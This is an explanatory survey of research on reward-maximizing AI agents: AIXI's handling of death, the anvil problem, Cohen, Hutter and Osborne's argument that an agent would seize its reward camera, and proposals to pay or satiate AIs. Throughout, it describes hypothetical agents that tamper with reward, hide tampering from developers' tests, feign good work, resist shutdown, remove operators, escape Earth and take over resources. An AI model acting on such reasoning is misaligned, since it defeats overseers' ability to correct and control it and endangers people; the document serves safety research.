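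AIXI's mathematics may not describe death at all. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability and the chance of death tend to coincide, and suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next.

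An agent could handle this ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest reward is 0, this assumption doesn't change its values, so it still avoids actions that might end its observations. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 at every later step, and the agent would avoid those actions instead of seeking them. The incentive to survive is therefore more robust than the incentive to die, although Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

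An agent that has to learn about its environment may also come to underestimate the danger it is in. Each step it survives gives it more reason to think it is safe, and it can't learn from the only possible contrary evidence, its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10 percent chance of dying at each step. After surviving 22 steps, it will think it is about ten times as likely to be safe as to be facing that risk.

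Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends towards 0 on the path it takes, however dangerous that path is. This doesn't apply to risks it avoids. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can keep believing that the fall would kill it. A wireheading agent might therefore stop worrying about shutdown attempts that it had survived by luck, but keep any precautions it had taken from the start.

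### The anvil problem

Unlike the original AIXI, Ring and Orseau's agent has its program inside the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI similarly assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite the way it chooses actions. Critics worry that an approximation of AIXI running on a real computer might drop an anvil on that computer to see what would happen.

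AIXI can't fix this by learning more, because it considers only environments that a program can at least approximately simulate, and AIXI itself is too complex for that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about an AIXI that might meet another AIXI. The true environment would then not be among the first AIXI's hypotheses, so mathematical results that assume it is would not apply.

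*The Problem with AIXI*, a critique written partly as a mock dialogue, predicts that AIXI, given enough time, would realize that its best policy was to seize its reward button and neutralize anyone who might stop it from pressing the button. It also says AIXI might destroy its own hardware, because it has no concept that its thinking depends on a physical object.

Training might not solve the problem. Suppose people punish the AI by pressing a button whenever it gets too close to a cliff. It could notice that their hands move towards the button just before each punishment, and conclude that it could approach the cliff painlessly if the hands were gone. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and jump to find out.

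Hutter thinks the problem won't matter in practice, according to a commenter on the dialogue who discussed it with him. An agent could watch itself act through its own camera, much as people see their own hands when they write, and so build a model of most of its hardware. Another commenter suggests that an agent might notice a computer whose outputs always matched its own actions. It could test the connection with a trivial change to the computer, since using an anvil would be very harmful if the connection were real. These replies are plausible if the agent has time to learn before it makes a fatal mistake, but neither commenter proves that it would.

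The case against AIXI is also less settled than it sounds. The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts the rest of the world. Wyeth and Hutter point out that people usually assume, without proof, that this would fail. They show that such an agent can fail to learn even a trivial environment that repeats each of its actions back to it. But their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

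The anvil problem gives some support to the self-limiting view, since an AI that wrecks its own computer is no longer a threat. But the AI would have stopped by accident, not because it had all it wanted, and it might have removed its operators first. Developers would also have a commercial reason to fix an AI that kept destroying expensive hardware. *The Problem with AIXI* adds that an AI with this flaw would need to fix it before it could improve itself much.

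Researchers have proposed several repairs. One, reflective AIXI, expands the agent's hypotheses to include environments as complex as the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, although it still requires unlimited computing power. A repair that let an agent foresee its own destruction would make it less likely to drop the anvil, but would also give it a reason to stop people from destroying it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that agents that take their own vulnerability into account will protect themselves in ways their designers didn't intend.

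## The agent that learns its goal from a number on a box

Ring and Orseau's survival result covers an agent that already knows how its world works, including the device that fakes its rewards. Developers are more likely to start with an agent that knows much less, send it rewards, and leave it to work out what the rewards are for. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that such an agent, if sufficiently advanced, would try to take control of the reward signal, even if the signal had never been wrong.

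The argument has six assumptions. Four lead to an agent that wants to control its reward signal, and the other two are about whether it could gain enough power to do so and beat anyone who resisted. Cohen goes through them in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody knows how to build such a box. Cohen uses it to rule out bad measurement as an explanation for what happens next.

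A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions change the number, because nobody can write out the rules of the real world and build them in, as they can with the rules of chess in a chess program.

Cohen says programmers have no clear way to turn a written instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions as intended, though he doesn't call it impossible. Language models now follow many written instructions, but developers train them to do this partly with rewards, which also have to reach the model through some physical channel.

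After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- On the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box.
- On the *proximal model*, the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Cohen takes the words from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which is to explain why a thought is about a distant object rather than the light or nerve signals that connect the thinker to it.

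As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so the agent's experience can't favor either model. Let $x$ be everything the agent has seen so far. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{distal} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{proximal} \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{distal})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{proximal})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{distal})}{\Pr(\text{proximal})}$$

Both models predict the same rewards, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The agent's relative confidence in the two models therefore stays where it started, however many accurate readings the box gives.

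### A piece of paper

The agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Say the box has been showing 0.6 and the agent writes 1 on the paper. The distal model predicts a reward of about 0.6, but the agent gets 1, as the proximal model predicts.

The agent may not be able to see the box behind the paper, but it has no reason to think the world became perfect at that moment. It can also repeat the test with 0.2 and 0.9. Each time the reward matches the number on the paper, the first fraction in the formula gets closer to zero, until the agent has in effect refuted the distal model.

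We can predict this result because we know how the equipment works. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so in any test where the number on the box differs from the number the camera reads, the reward will match the camera's number. As long as the equipment keeps working, no test could lead the agent to reject the proximal model and keep the distal one.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors say that the agent would now focus on the number the camera sees. From then on, it would plan ways to raise that number. Improving the world is a slow and uncertain way to do that, while showing the camera the piece of paper has already worked.

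The paper test doesn't rule out models that locate the reward even closer to the agent. The reward might equal the number sent down the wire from the camera, or the number in a memory cell. If the agent later sent its own signal down the wire, it would reject the camera model just as it rejected the box model. That change wouldn't help the developers, because the wire and memory-cell models also let the agent get a high reward without improving the world.

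The agent might get the same evidence without planning a test. Suppose glare on the lens made the program misread 0.3 as 0.8, and the agent had some other way to tell what the box displayed. It would then have evidence that its reward follows the camera rather than the box. Long-running equipment has faults, so an agent that never experiments could still learn this.

### Forming hypotheses and testing them

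The four assumptions behind this story are, in plain words:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start out with a large bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models, and both predict that the test will cost little.

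Cohen defends these assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. For the assumption about hypotheses, he gives the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. A human therapist can think of possible causes of the depression and guess which might respond to treatment. An agent that was worse at this could hardly do better than the therapist.

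That doesn't show that the agent would form hypotheses about its reward. Cohen accepts that an agent could play superhuman chess by trying to win, without considering where reward comes from. Some researchers go further and argue that training doesn't usually produce agents that aim at reward.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what raises the score, and the rest to raise it. Such an agent treats its observations as evidence about what it should be trying to achieve. Cohen thinks it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere. The example is convincing for games, but it is less clear that an agent would apply the strategy to the equipment that delivers its reward, and Cohen offers no experiment showing that it would.

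The assumption that the agent learns rationally is easier to defend in general than for any particular design. An agent that was bad at choosing which facts to learn would struggle to do anything difficult. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that choose well, either because developers design them that way or because training selects for it.

But Cohen has designed an agent for which the assumption fails. This pessimistic agent expects the worst that its plausible models of the world allow, so it avoids experiments whose results it can't foresee. Developers could also break the assumption by accident. Many already penalize systems during training for straying too far from behavior copied from people. This could discourage an agent from holding paper in front of a camera to find out what its goal is, because people rarely do that. Cohen thinks the penalty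 will become much less useful once reinforcement learning produces systems that are better than people at most things. That is a guess about what developers will want, and they might keep the penalty because it makes their systems more predictable.

### How unlikely the proximal model can be

Whether an agent starts with a bias against the proximal model depends on what else it has to understand. Cohen's strongest counterexample to his own assumption is an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. It can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chess board and that winning brings reward. The proximal model is much more complicated, because it has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won.

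Such an agent would be right to ignore the proximal model. It would also struggle to test that model, since it can only move chess pieces. To do so, it would have to find a pattern of pawn moves that sent some message to the people watching.

An agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little to what it already knows. Cohen expects developers to start many advanced agents with a ready-made model of the world, as they now start from pretrained systems, and this would further reduce the complexity that the proximal model adds. He also compares an agent that rules out the proximal model in advance to a dogmatic person, because it would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too and be less capable as a result.

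Developers could try to keep agents in small artificial worlds, as they did with AlphaTensor, which searches a fairly small mathematical space for faster ways to multiply matrices. It can do this without modeling itself as a program on a computer. Cohen replies that people had to spot that this problem was worth solving, and that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than people could, so developers with real-world goals would have little reason to keep it in a small world. This argument is plausible for a company that wants an agent to run a business, but less so for one that already knows which algorithms it wants to improve.

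The argument can hold even if the agent finds the intended explanation quite a bit more plausible. In a forum comment, Cohen says wireheading would probably still be worth trying, just in case, if testing it would sacrifice little reward and the agent has a long horizon.

A simple calculation shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the agent gets an average reward of 0.6 per step from its work and could get 1 per step by controlling the camera. A test takes one step, and the agent gets no reward during it. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of $q$ and cares equally about the next $H$ steps, the test pays when

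$$0.4\,qH > 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad H > \frac{1.5}{q}$$

If this agent, like AIXI, halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, and each step takes a second, the results are:

| Extra length of the proximal model | Starting probability | Horizon needed for the test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | 26 minutes |
| 20 bits | about 1 in 1 million | 18 days |
| 30 bits | about 1 in 1 billion | 51 years |

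At 100 bits, the horizon would have to be much longer than the age of the universe. The chess agent would probably need a horizon at least that long, because describing the Earth and a computer from scratch would take far more than 100 bits. An agent that already understands its own camera might need only a few extra bits. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for an agent that works in the real world and plans months ahead, but not for one that knows nothing beyond its game.

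One of the podcast's hosts suggests that developers create the bias on purpose by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards aren't real. Cohen points out that they need some way to tell the agent this, such as pressing a button. The agent could then suppose that its reward equals the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This slightly longer version of the proximal model fits all the evidence.

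Each trick of this kind makes the proximal model more complicated without changing the distal model. Cohen thinks that enough of them might produce an agent that never considers the proximal model, and he would like researchers to find out. In the calculation above, each extra bit doubles the horizon the agent needs, so 20 independent tricks that each added one bit would multiply that horizon by about a million. But the tricks might not be independent, because an agent might sum them all up with the short rule "the reward counts unless the developers say otherwise".

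### When a test costs too much

Cohen defends the assumption that the agent can run a test while giving up little reward by arguing that an advanced agent has a great many possible actions. Anyone who denies the assumption must claim that none of those actions would work as such a test, and he thinks people are unlikely to be clever enough to block every one that would. This puts the burden of proof on those who deny the assumption, which is fair for an agent that can move around a building but less fair for one that can only output a few words.

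A short horizon is the simplest way for the assumption to fail. In the example above, an agent that cares about just its next five rewards would test the models only if it gave the proximal one a probability above 30 percent. Cohen's own example is an agent that cares about five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other, so it clearly shouldn't bother with a test.

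Punishment can also make a test expensive. Suppose there is a chance $p$ that people will notice the paper and shut the agent down for good. The agent then risks losing 0.6 per step for the rest of its horizon, in the hope of gaining 0.4 per step over the same period. Ignoring the small cost of the test itself, it pays when

$$(1-p)\,0.4\,qH > 0.6\,pH, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1.5\,p}{1-p}$$

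How far ahead the agent plans doesn't affect whether it runs the test, because the horizon cancels out of the calculation. If the agent thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being caught, it will run the test only if it gives the proximal model a probability above about 1.5 percent. An agent that gives that model a probability of 1 in 1,000 won't run the test.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a long horizon makes the test worthwhile, but it works only if the agent can't find a safer test. A piece of paper is easy to notice, but a smudge on the lens that makes a 6 look like an 8 might not be. The agent could also wait for an accidental fault to give it the answer.

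The agent's choice depends on the loss it expects, and that expectation may be wrong. The cautious agent in *AIXIjs*, for example, never learned that the traps it expected weren't there. Developers might be somewhat safer if an agent overestimates how closely they are watching it, as long as nothing corrects the mistake.

An agent that no longer sees its reward can't test which of the two models is right. It might still care about the reward it would have received, but both models would predict the same observations from then on, whatever it did. Cohen acknowledges in his essay that the original argument should have stated separately that a test is possible. He avoids the need for this by treating an impossible test as one with an infinite cost.

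He doubts that many developers would build such an agent, because he expects advanced systems to benefit greatly from continuing to learn. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning and then deploy them with frozen parameters. Frozen parameters alone don't guarantee that the assumption fails, because a system might have settled the question during training or might treat what users say to it as new evidence about its goal.

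In the essay, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail in practice. The estimates are for agents capable of taking over the world, run by people who make no effort to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately makes the estimates generous to people who disagree with him, so they aren't his best guesses.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails for a given share of agents | Chance that it fails for at least 90% of agents |
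|---|---|---|
| Human-level hypotheses | 10% (for at least 5% of agents) | not given |
| Rational learning | 40% (for at least 40%) | 5% |
| No large bias | 25% (for at least 35%) | 3% |
| Cheap test | 30% (for at least 30%) | 3% |

No data support these numbers, and Cohen's own doubts may be much smaller. In the interview, he says the assumption that the agent would lose little by running tests is very likely to hold. Even if many agents broke an assumption, a single agent that met all six could be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen puts the chance that every one of these agents breaks at least one assumption at 10 percent, on the same generous terms.

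### A reward with nothing wrong with it

The number on the box is always accurate, so the developers haven't rewarded the wrong thing. This differs from the usual examples of reward hacking, such as a system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it implies that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. That wouldn't help here, since the number is already right.

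If the agent were convinced of the distal model, it would try to make the world better, because the box measures how good the world is. Cohen says that even this agent might seek power, to make sure everything went well. The outcome would also depend on what the reward measured. Suppose a person types in how satisfied they are. If the agent believed its reward came from the person's actual satisfaction, rather than from the keyboard, it would have a reason not to take over the world, since the person might hate that.

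The agent's behavior is also not a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from its training. In a standard example, an agent playing a game earns reward by reaching a star that is always on the right during training. It may learn to go right, and keep doing so when the star is on the left. Cohen describes this as a failure to keep an open mind. A better agent would try one direction, see whether it got the reward, and adjust. The agent with the camera does this and reaches the correct conclusion.

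Marklund and colleagues reach a similarly bleak conclusion with a different model, in which a designer sends the agent a message about what the designer wants. The agent builds a reward function from the message, learns how the world works, and then maximizes that function. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the message is impossibly long. In their example of an agent that maintains software, describing one acceptable future might take terabytes, and the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them in case some turned out to be unreachable.

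In that model, the trouble comes from an imperfect goal that stays fixed while the agent learns about the world. The agent never has to infer what its reward depends on, so it can't mistake the message for the goal. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might do better if the agent kept updating its goal from feedback, but they leave this for future work. Feedback would correct the agent's mistakes about what people want, but if Cohen is right, it would also create a new problem by giving a capable agent a channel to control.

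### Richer feedback

Cohen doesn't expect that giving the agent more informative feedback than a single number would solve the problem, because any feedback has to reach the agent physically. A chatbot might take remarks such as "perfect, that's great" as evidence that it was doing well. It could then suppose that its goal was to satisfy the user, or to have its microphone pick up those words.

Developers could instead tell the agent how good each of its actions is, taking long-term consequences into account. But people can't foresee the consequences of an advanced agent's more inventive plans, so the agent would end up taking whichever action a person would consider most promising. In Cohen's view, the agent would then be no more capable and no safer than a system that imitates people. Telling the agent only which of two actions is better has much the same result. He considers imitation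 fairly safe, so the main drawback is that developers wouldn't get the abilities they wanted from a planning agent.

People could also rate hypothetical histories, telling the agent how good the world would be if it had taken certain actions and made certain observations. This may not let them mark down the paper trick before the agent tries it, because they see only the list of actions and observations. If one of the actions secretly starts a program that makes everything the agent observes look normal, they might give the history a high rating. The agent would then learn that a history is good if it looks good to the person rating it, and would have a reason to control what the record showed.

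Another option is to give the agent the rule for calculating reward instead of the rewards themselves. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, so it has no reason to change that function, like the chess agent that leaves its own code alone. But if the function takes observations as input, the agent can get a high score by controlling what it observes. Cohen says Everitt and colleagues' solution to this problem works only if the agent starts with a correct model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

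The developers could stop sending rewards and use *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent watches people, assumes they act for a purpose, infers that purpose and adopts it. The agent still has to receive a record of what people did. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says the agent could suppose that people acted to do good, or that they acted to get human-like actions entered into the machine that stores the record. If it believed the second explanation, it would take over the machine and keep entering such actions. He adds that the agent may find this explanation less plausible from the start than the corresponding one about reward, so the assumption that it has no large bias against it is weaker here.

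## From controlling the signal to competing for all resources

The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's thought experiment has learned that its reward depends on the number its camera sees, so it can get the highest possible reward by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it to the camera. That wouldn't hurt anyone by itself. The danger, they argue, is that the agent would never consider its camera safe enough.

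### Every joule

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because it keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera will record a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that less likely, for example by building thicker walls, spare cameras and defences against asteroids. If the agent won, people would have no energy left to live on.

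The agent could do this without disliking people, because even people who couldn't threaten the camera would use energy that could help protect it.

On Hear This Idea, a host suggests that the agent could do something much smaller, such as sealing off its room and showing the camera pieces of paper. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen replies. The host says there must be some trade-off with the resources this would take. Cohen answers that people feel it is bad to spend energy, but that it's unclear how to build this feeling into an agent. A reward maximizer would take any action that cut its chance of losing the maximum reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in 10 million.

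Cohen also thinks that a small intervention would fail long before a comet came, because people would notice it and turn the agent off.

### Whether the agent could win

Wanting all the energy on Earth is harmless in an agent that can't get it. The last two of the argument's six assumptions are about ability. In plain words, they are:

- **Assumption 5:** If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
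- **Assumption 6:** A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumption 5 is meant to show that some sequence of actions would give the agent control, and assumption 6 is meant to show that the agent would find that sequence and carry it out while people resisted.

Assumption 5 is weak as a general rule. No theory rules out one person talking every head of state into resigning, but nobody thinks this is likely. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that can run programs on many computers, hire people and operate robots.

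Even an agent that can only produce text has more options than it seems. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes a 2002 role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade its human operator to give it more access to the world. The three people who played the operator had believed nothing he could say would sway them, but two gave in. We can infer little about trained operators from three players in a game, though, and persuading one person is much easier than taking over the world.

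Cohen accepts that assumption 5 can fail. Developers could seal an AI and its operator in a room for each episode, with tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. He gives a 15 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least 10 percent of the agents his estimates cover. He doesn't expect many developers to use a sealed room unless the law requires it or they are trying to avoid his assumptions.

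Cohen gives assumption 6 only a 5 percent chance of failing for even 1 percent of these agents. This is less bold than it sounds, because he has already defined them as AIs that could take over the world if they wanted to. He acknowledges that the assumption amounts to claiming that such an AI is a coherent concept. He makes no claim about AIs that are only as clever as Einstein. Whether anyone will build an AI that meets his definition remains open. People would start out in control of the power stations, the armies and the off switch, so an AI could be a much better strategist than they are and still lose.

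### Whether a safer camera is worth a fight

Suppose the agent's chance of losing its reward is one in a million, and it could reduce this to one in 10 million by seizing a country's power stations. If losing the fight means being switched off for good, fighting is worthwhile only when the chance of defeat is below about one in 1.1 million. Such a small gain in security therefore justifies taking energy only from people who have almost no chance of stopping the agent.

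Cohen uses similar reasoning in the interview to explain why the agent wouldn't tamper with its own computer. An agent that is almost certain of maximum reward forever has good reason to avoid anything that has never been done before, because it might go wrong. The same reasoning seems to apply to a war against humanity, which would also be new.

But people are a much bigger danger to the agent than comets, because they are likely to switch it off. In the earlier numerical example, a patient agent would act against that danger even if its chance of success was only slightly above 10 percent. So the agent could have a good reason to fight people while they can still threaten it. Once it had won, taking the remaining energy would carry almost no risk, so a tiny gain in safety would be reason enough. The claim about every joule is therefore much stronger for an agent that has already won than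 for one deciding whether to start a fight.

Discounting also changes what the agent will risk. Let $h$ be the chance each year that a comet destroys the camera, and suppose that a fortress would remove this danger completely. The agent gets a reward of 1 per year, and losing the fight for the materials would end its reward for good. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the reward is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-h))$ without the fortress and $1/(1-\gamma)$ with it. The agent should fight if its chance of defeat is below

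$$c = \frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma+\gamma h}$$

If the comet risk is one in 100 million per year, which is an invented figure, the results are:

| Agent's horizon | Highest chance of defeat worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 11 million |
| 100 years | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion years | 10 in 11 |

An agent with a horizon of a century would almost never fight over comets, while one with a horizon of a billion years would fight even if it expected to lose. Discounting makes the agent less willing to take risks for distant benefits, but even the 10-year agent would build the fortress if it could do so without risk or delay.

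### A maximum that has to last

An agent that already gets the maximum reward of 1 can't increase its reward at the current step, but its goal also includes getting a 1 at every later step. The self-limiting view, which holds that such an agent has nothing left to gain, is therefore true only of the current step. Similarly, someone who already gets the highest possible pension can't raise the monthly payment but still has a reason to care whether the pension fund goes bankrupt.

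A limit on its total discounted reward doesn't stop the agent from seeking more resources either, because it expects to reach that limit only if the risk of interruption is exactly zero. Each extra wall around the camera raises its expected total by less than the last one did, but an agent with no other use for the energy would still build the next wall.

A computer's limited precision could stop the expansion by accident. The standard 64-bit floating-point format rounds a probability of $1-10^{-17}$ to 1, so an agent that stored its chance of success this way would see no benefit in reducing its risk further. If it stored its chance of failure instead, it would still see the benefit, because the same format can represent numbers far smaller than $10^{-17}$.

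Diminishing returns matter much more if the agent also has another goal. In his essay, Cohen considers an agent that no longer sees its reward, so it can't find out whether the reward depends on the box or the camera. Its best option is to act on both possibilities. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it with vast resources, while also devoting vast resources to making the world better. Neither aim would dominate the other, because the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Cohen thinks a sufficiently capable agent could come close to the maximum on both.

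If so, the agent can get nearly all the value of a safe camera without using all the energy. Even a modest concern for something else could then lead it to spend some of the energy on that, although people would benefit only if this happened to keep them alive. The claim that the agent would take every joule strictly holds only for an agent that wants nothing but reward.

### Hiding or leaving

An agent could try to hide its tampering to avoid a fight. Developers would look for signs of tampering, and Cohen describes a simple test in which they never give a reward above 0.9 and check whether the agent's own model predicts rewards of 1. But if the agent learned that it would lose everything by failing this test, it would take as much reward as it could while still passing.

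Hiding might work for years, but the agent would still depend on people for electricity and repairs, and they might replace it for reasons unrelated to the tampering. An agent with a long horizon would therefore have a reason to use that time to become less dependent on them, though one with a short horizon might just stay hidden.

Leaving Earth would get the agent away from people and give it access to far more energy. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an agent that could collect the rest would gain very little by taking Earth's share too. Leaving could be the best choice for an agent strong enough to escape but not to win a war safely. But it might not keep people safe permanently, because they could build another AI that threatened the first one's reward, and the first one might come back to prevent this once it was strong enough.

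### Paying the agent

People could also offer the agent reward in return for good behavior. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes works through a simple version in which an AI's reward comes from a button on a wall. Its developers press the button a few times while the AI watches, so that it comes to want more presses, as a person might get hooked on a drug. They then promise to press the button in return for work.

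Byrnes imagines giving the AI $100,000 and offering to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. He would wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants checked for crimes and other tricks. The AI would have a good reason to cooperate as long as it trusted him and couldn't manipulate him or take the button. Byrnes still calls this a terrible plan, and examines it partly because he expects people to be tempted to try it.

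He quotes a more elaborate scheme from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. It limits the AI's total utility to keep it cooperative. The AI values secret strings of numbers, which people hand over one at a time and can destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on.

Suppose 100 units of utility remain, so the next string is worth 99 and all later strings together are worth 1. If cooperating carries a 1 percent risk of losing the next string, and similar odds for later ones, then cooperating is worth about 99 units. If rebelling carries a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, then rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 99 + 1, or about 98 units, even if it makes every later string certain, so the AI should cooperate. A limit on utility helps here because it makes the distant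 future nearly worthless, which a limit on the reward at each step doesn't do.

Bostrom himself points out that the AI might not trust people to give it the secret strings. People could change their minds, demand more or fail to notice that the AI had done its part, and together these risks might be greater than the risk of seizing the strings. Byrnes adds that developers don't know how to give an AI a utility function like this one. He thinks some version of the secret strings could still work with current ideas about training, but would be only slightly better than a button.

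*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give an AI what it wants so that it has less reason to attempt a takeover. How well this works also depends on trust. If developers offer an AI 99 percent of what it wants and it is 90 percent sure they will deliver, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89 percent. This may be enough for an AI that wants high reward on one task at a time. An agent that wants reward to last must also consider whether people will keep providing it. If it sees a 1 percent chance each year that they will stop for good, the chance that they continue for a century is only 37 percent. The post doesn't claim that this approach would restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

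*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that bargains depend on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. A predator that hunted its prey to extinction would starve. But developers design AIs to do the things people do, so an AI might be more like an invasive species that displaces a native one. On this view, an AI that wanted to preserve itself would probably keep a bargain only until it could take over.

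Some strong countries and companies keep promises to weak ones, often because courts or allies would punish a broken promise or their reputation would suffer. A single AI that had taken control of everything would face none of these consequences. If several powerful AIs depended on each other's promises, a bargain with people might last longer.

Byrnes is unsure what the AI would do once it could take the button. It might force people to press the button over and over, drug or brainwash them into wanting to, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. He expects it would probably want to kill most or all people if it could, to stop them from interfering. But it might instead keep people alive as enthusiastic button pressers, which would also be a bad outcome.

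A commenter doubts that the AI would keep wanting the button, since many people addicted to drugs want to stop wanting them. Byrnes replies that these people want to stop because the drug competes with their other desires, and that his plan turns off the AI's other desires first. His example is useful because the AI wants a button press, which is an event in the world, rather than a number in its memory. It could have the same reason to take power as the agent with the camera, even if it never concludes that its reward is only a signal.

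### Preparing to tamper later

An AI might have reasons to seek power long before it could take control of its reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare training an AI with rewards to training a bear. A trainer gives a cub fish when it behaves well. Once the cub is a grown grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it has no reason to care what the trainer wants.

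During training, people watch the AI closely and it gets no chance to tamper with its reward. Later it may learn how computers and reinforcement learning work, and realize that every past reward involved a high number in some memory location. It could then predict that changing that number directly would bring the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked.

The AI could also predict that people would shut it down if they caught it tampering with its reward. It would therefore need to wait until it could take over, which would give it reasons to preserve itself, deceive people and gain power in the meantime. It might even do its assigned work well only to avoid suspicion.

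The bear analogy helps explain why training might stop working, but not why an AI would want unlimited resources, because a bear stops eating once it is full. Bengio and colleagues explain the unlimited demand by the AI wanting its reward to continue until the end of time, which would require a steady supply of electricity and spare parts and perhaps control of much of the economy.

They also describe reinforcement learning as maximizing discounted reward, and discounting could greatly weaken the argument. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values a chance to tamper 1,000 steps away at about 1/23,000 of what it would be worth today. With a factor of 0.9999, the chance keeps 90 percent of its value. The argument is convincing if the AI expects its chance to come within its horizon, but much less so otherwise.

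Bengio and colleagues base their argument that tampering is the best policy on the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, so it isn't independent support for that paper's conclusion. Their argument also concerns the policy that would earn the most reward over the long term, which training may not find. They say only that a sufficiently intelligent AI with enough ways to act would plausibly tamper.

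The argument is hard to test, because an AI that was waiting for its chance would behave like one that did as it was told. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could pretend to replace an AI with a new version and see whether it tried to escape, since an AI that expected to be replaced might act before its plan was ready. Developers would have to do this extremely carefully, in an isolated computer environment.

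### How Cohen gets to 39 percent

In his essay, Cohen estimates at least a 39 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe if people build AI of roughly human ability by 2070. He reaches this figure by listing the ways people might survive, giving each a generous probability and adding them up.

| How people survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against dangerous agents | 20% |
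| A smaller group stops everyone else, using conventional weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A smaller group stops everyone else, using a very advanced AI that breaks one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Almost nobody runs very advanced agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every agent that careless developers run breaks at least one assumption | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

Cohen adds the numbers as if no two of these could happen together, which makes the total as high as possible. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 48 percent, leaving a 52 percent chance of catastrophe. His estimates for the individual assumptions, such as the 15 percent for assumption 5, support the 10 percent in the last row and aren't added separately.

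The calculation treats catastrophe as certain if none of the five happens. But the six assumptions imply only that an agent would want to control its reward and could probably win the power to do so. To conclude that everyone would die, one also has to assume that the agent would find the fight worth the risk, that it would value nothing that kept people alive, and that no other powerful AI would get in its way. If these extra premises had an 80 percent chance of all being true, the 39 percent would fall to about 31 percent.

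Cohen has reasons to think the true figure is higher. The total uses generous estimates and leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent with no incentive to gain unlimited power might seek it anyway because its training went wrong.

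## How a reward maximizer differs from a paperclip maximizer

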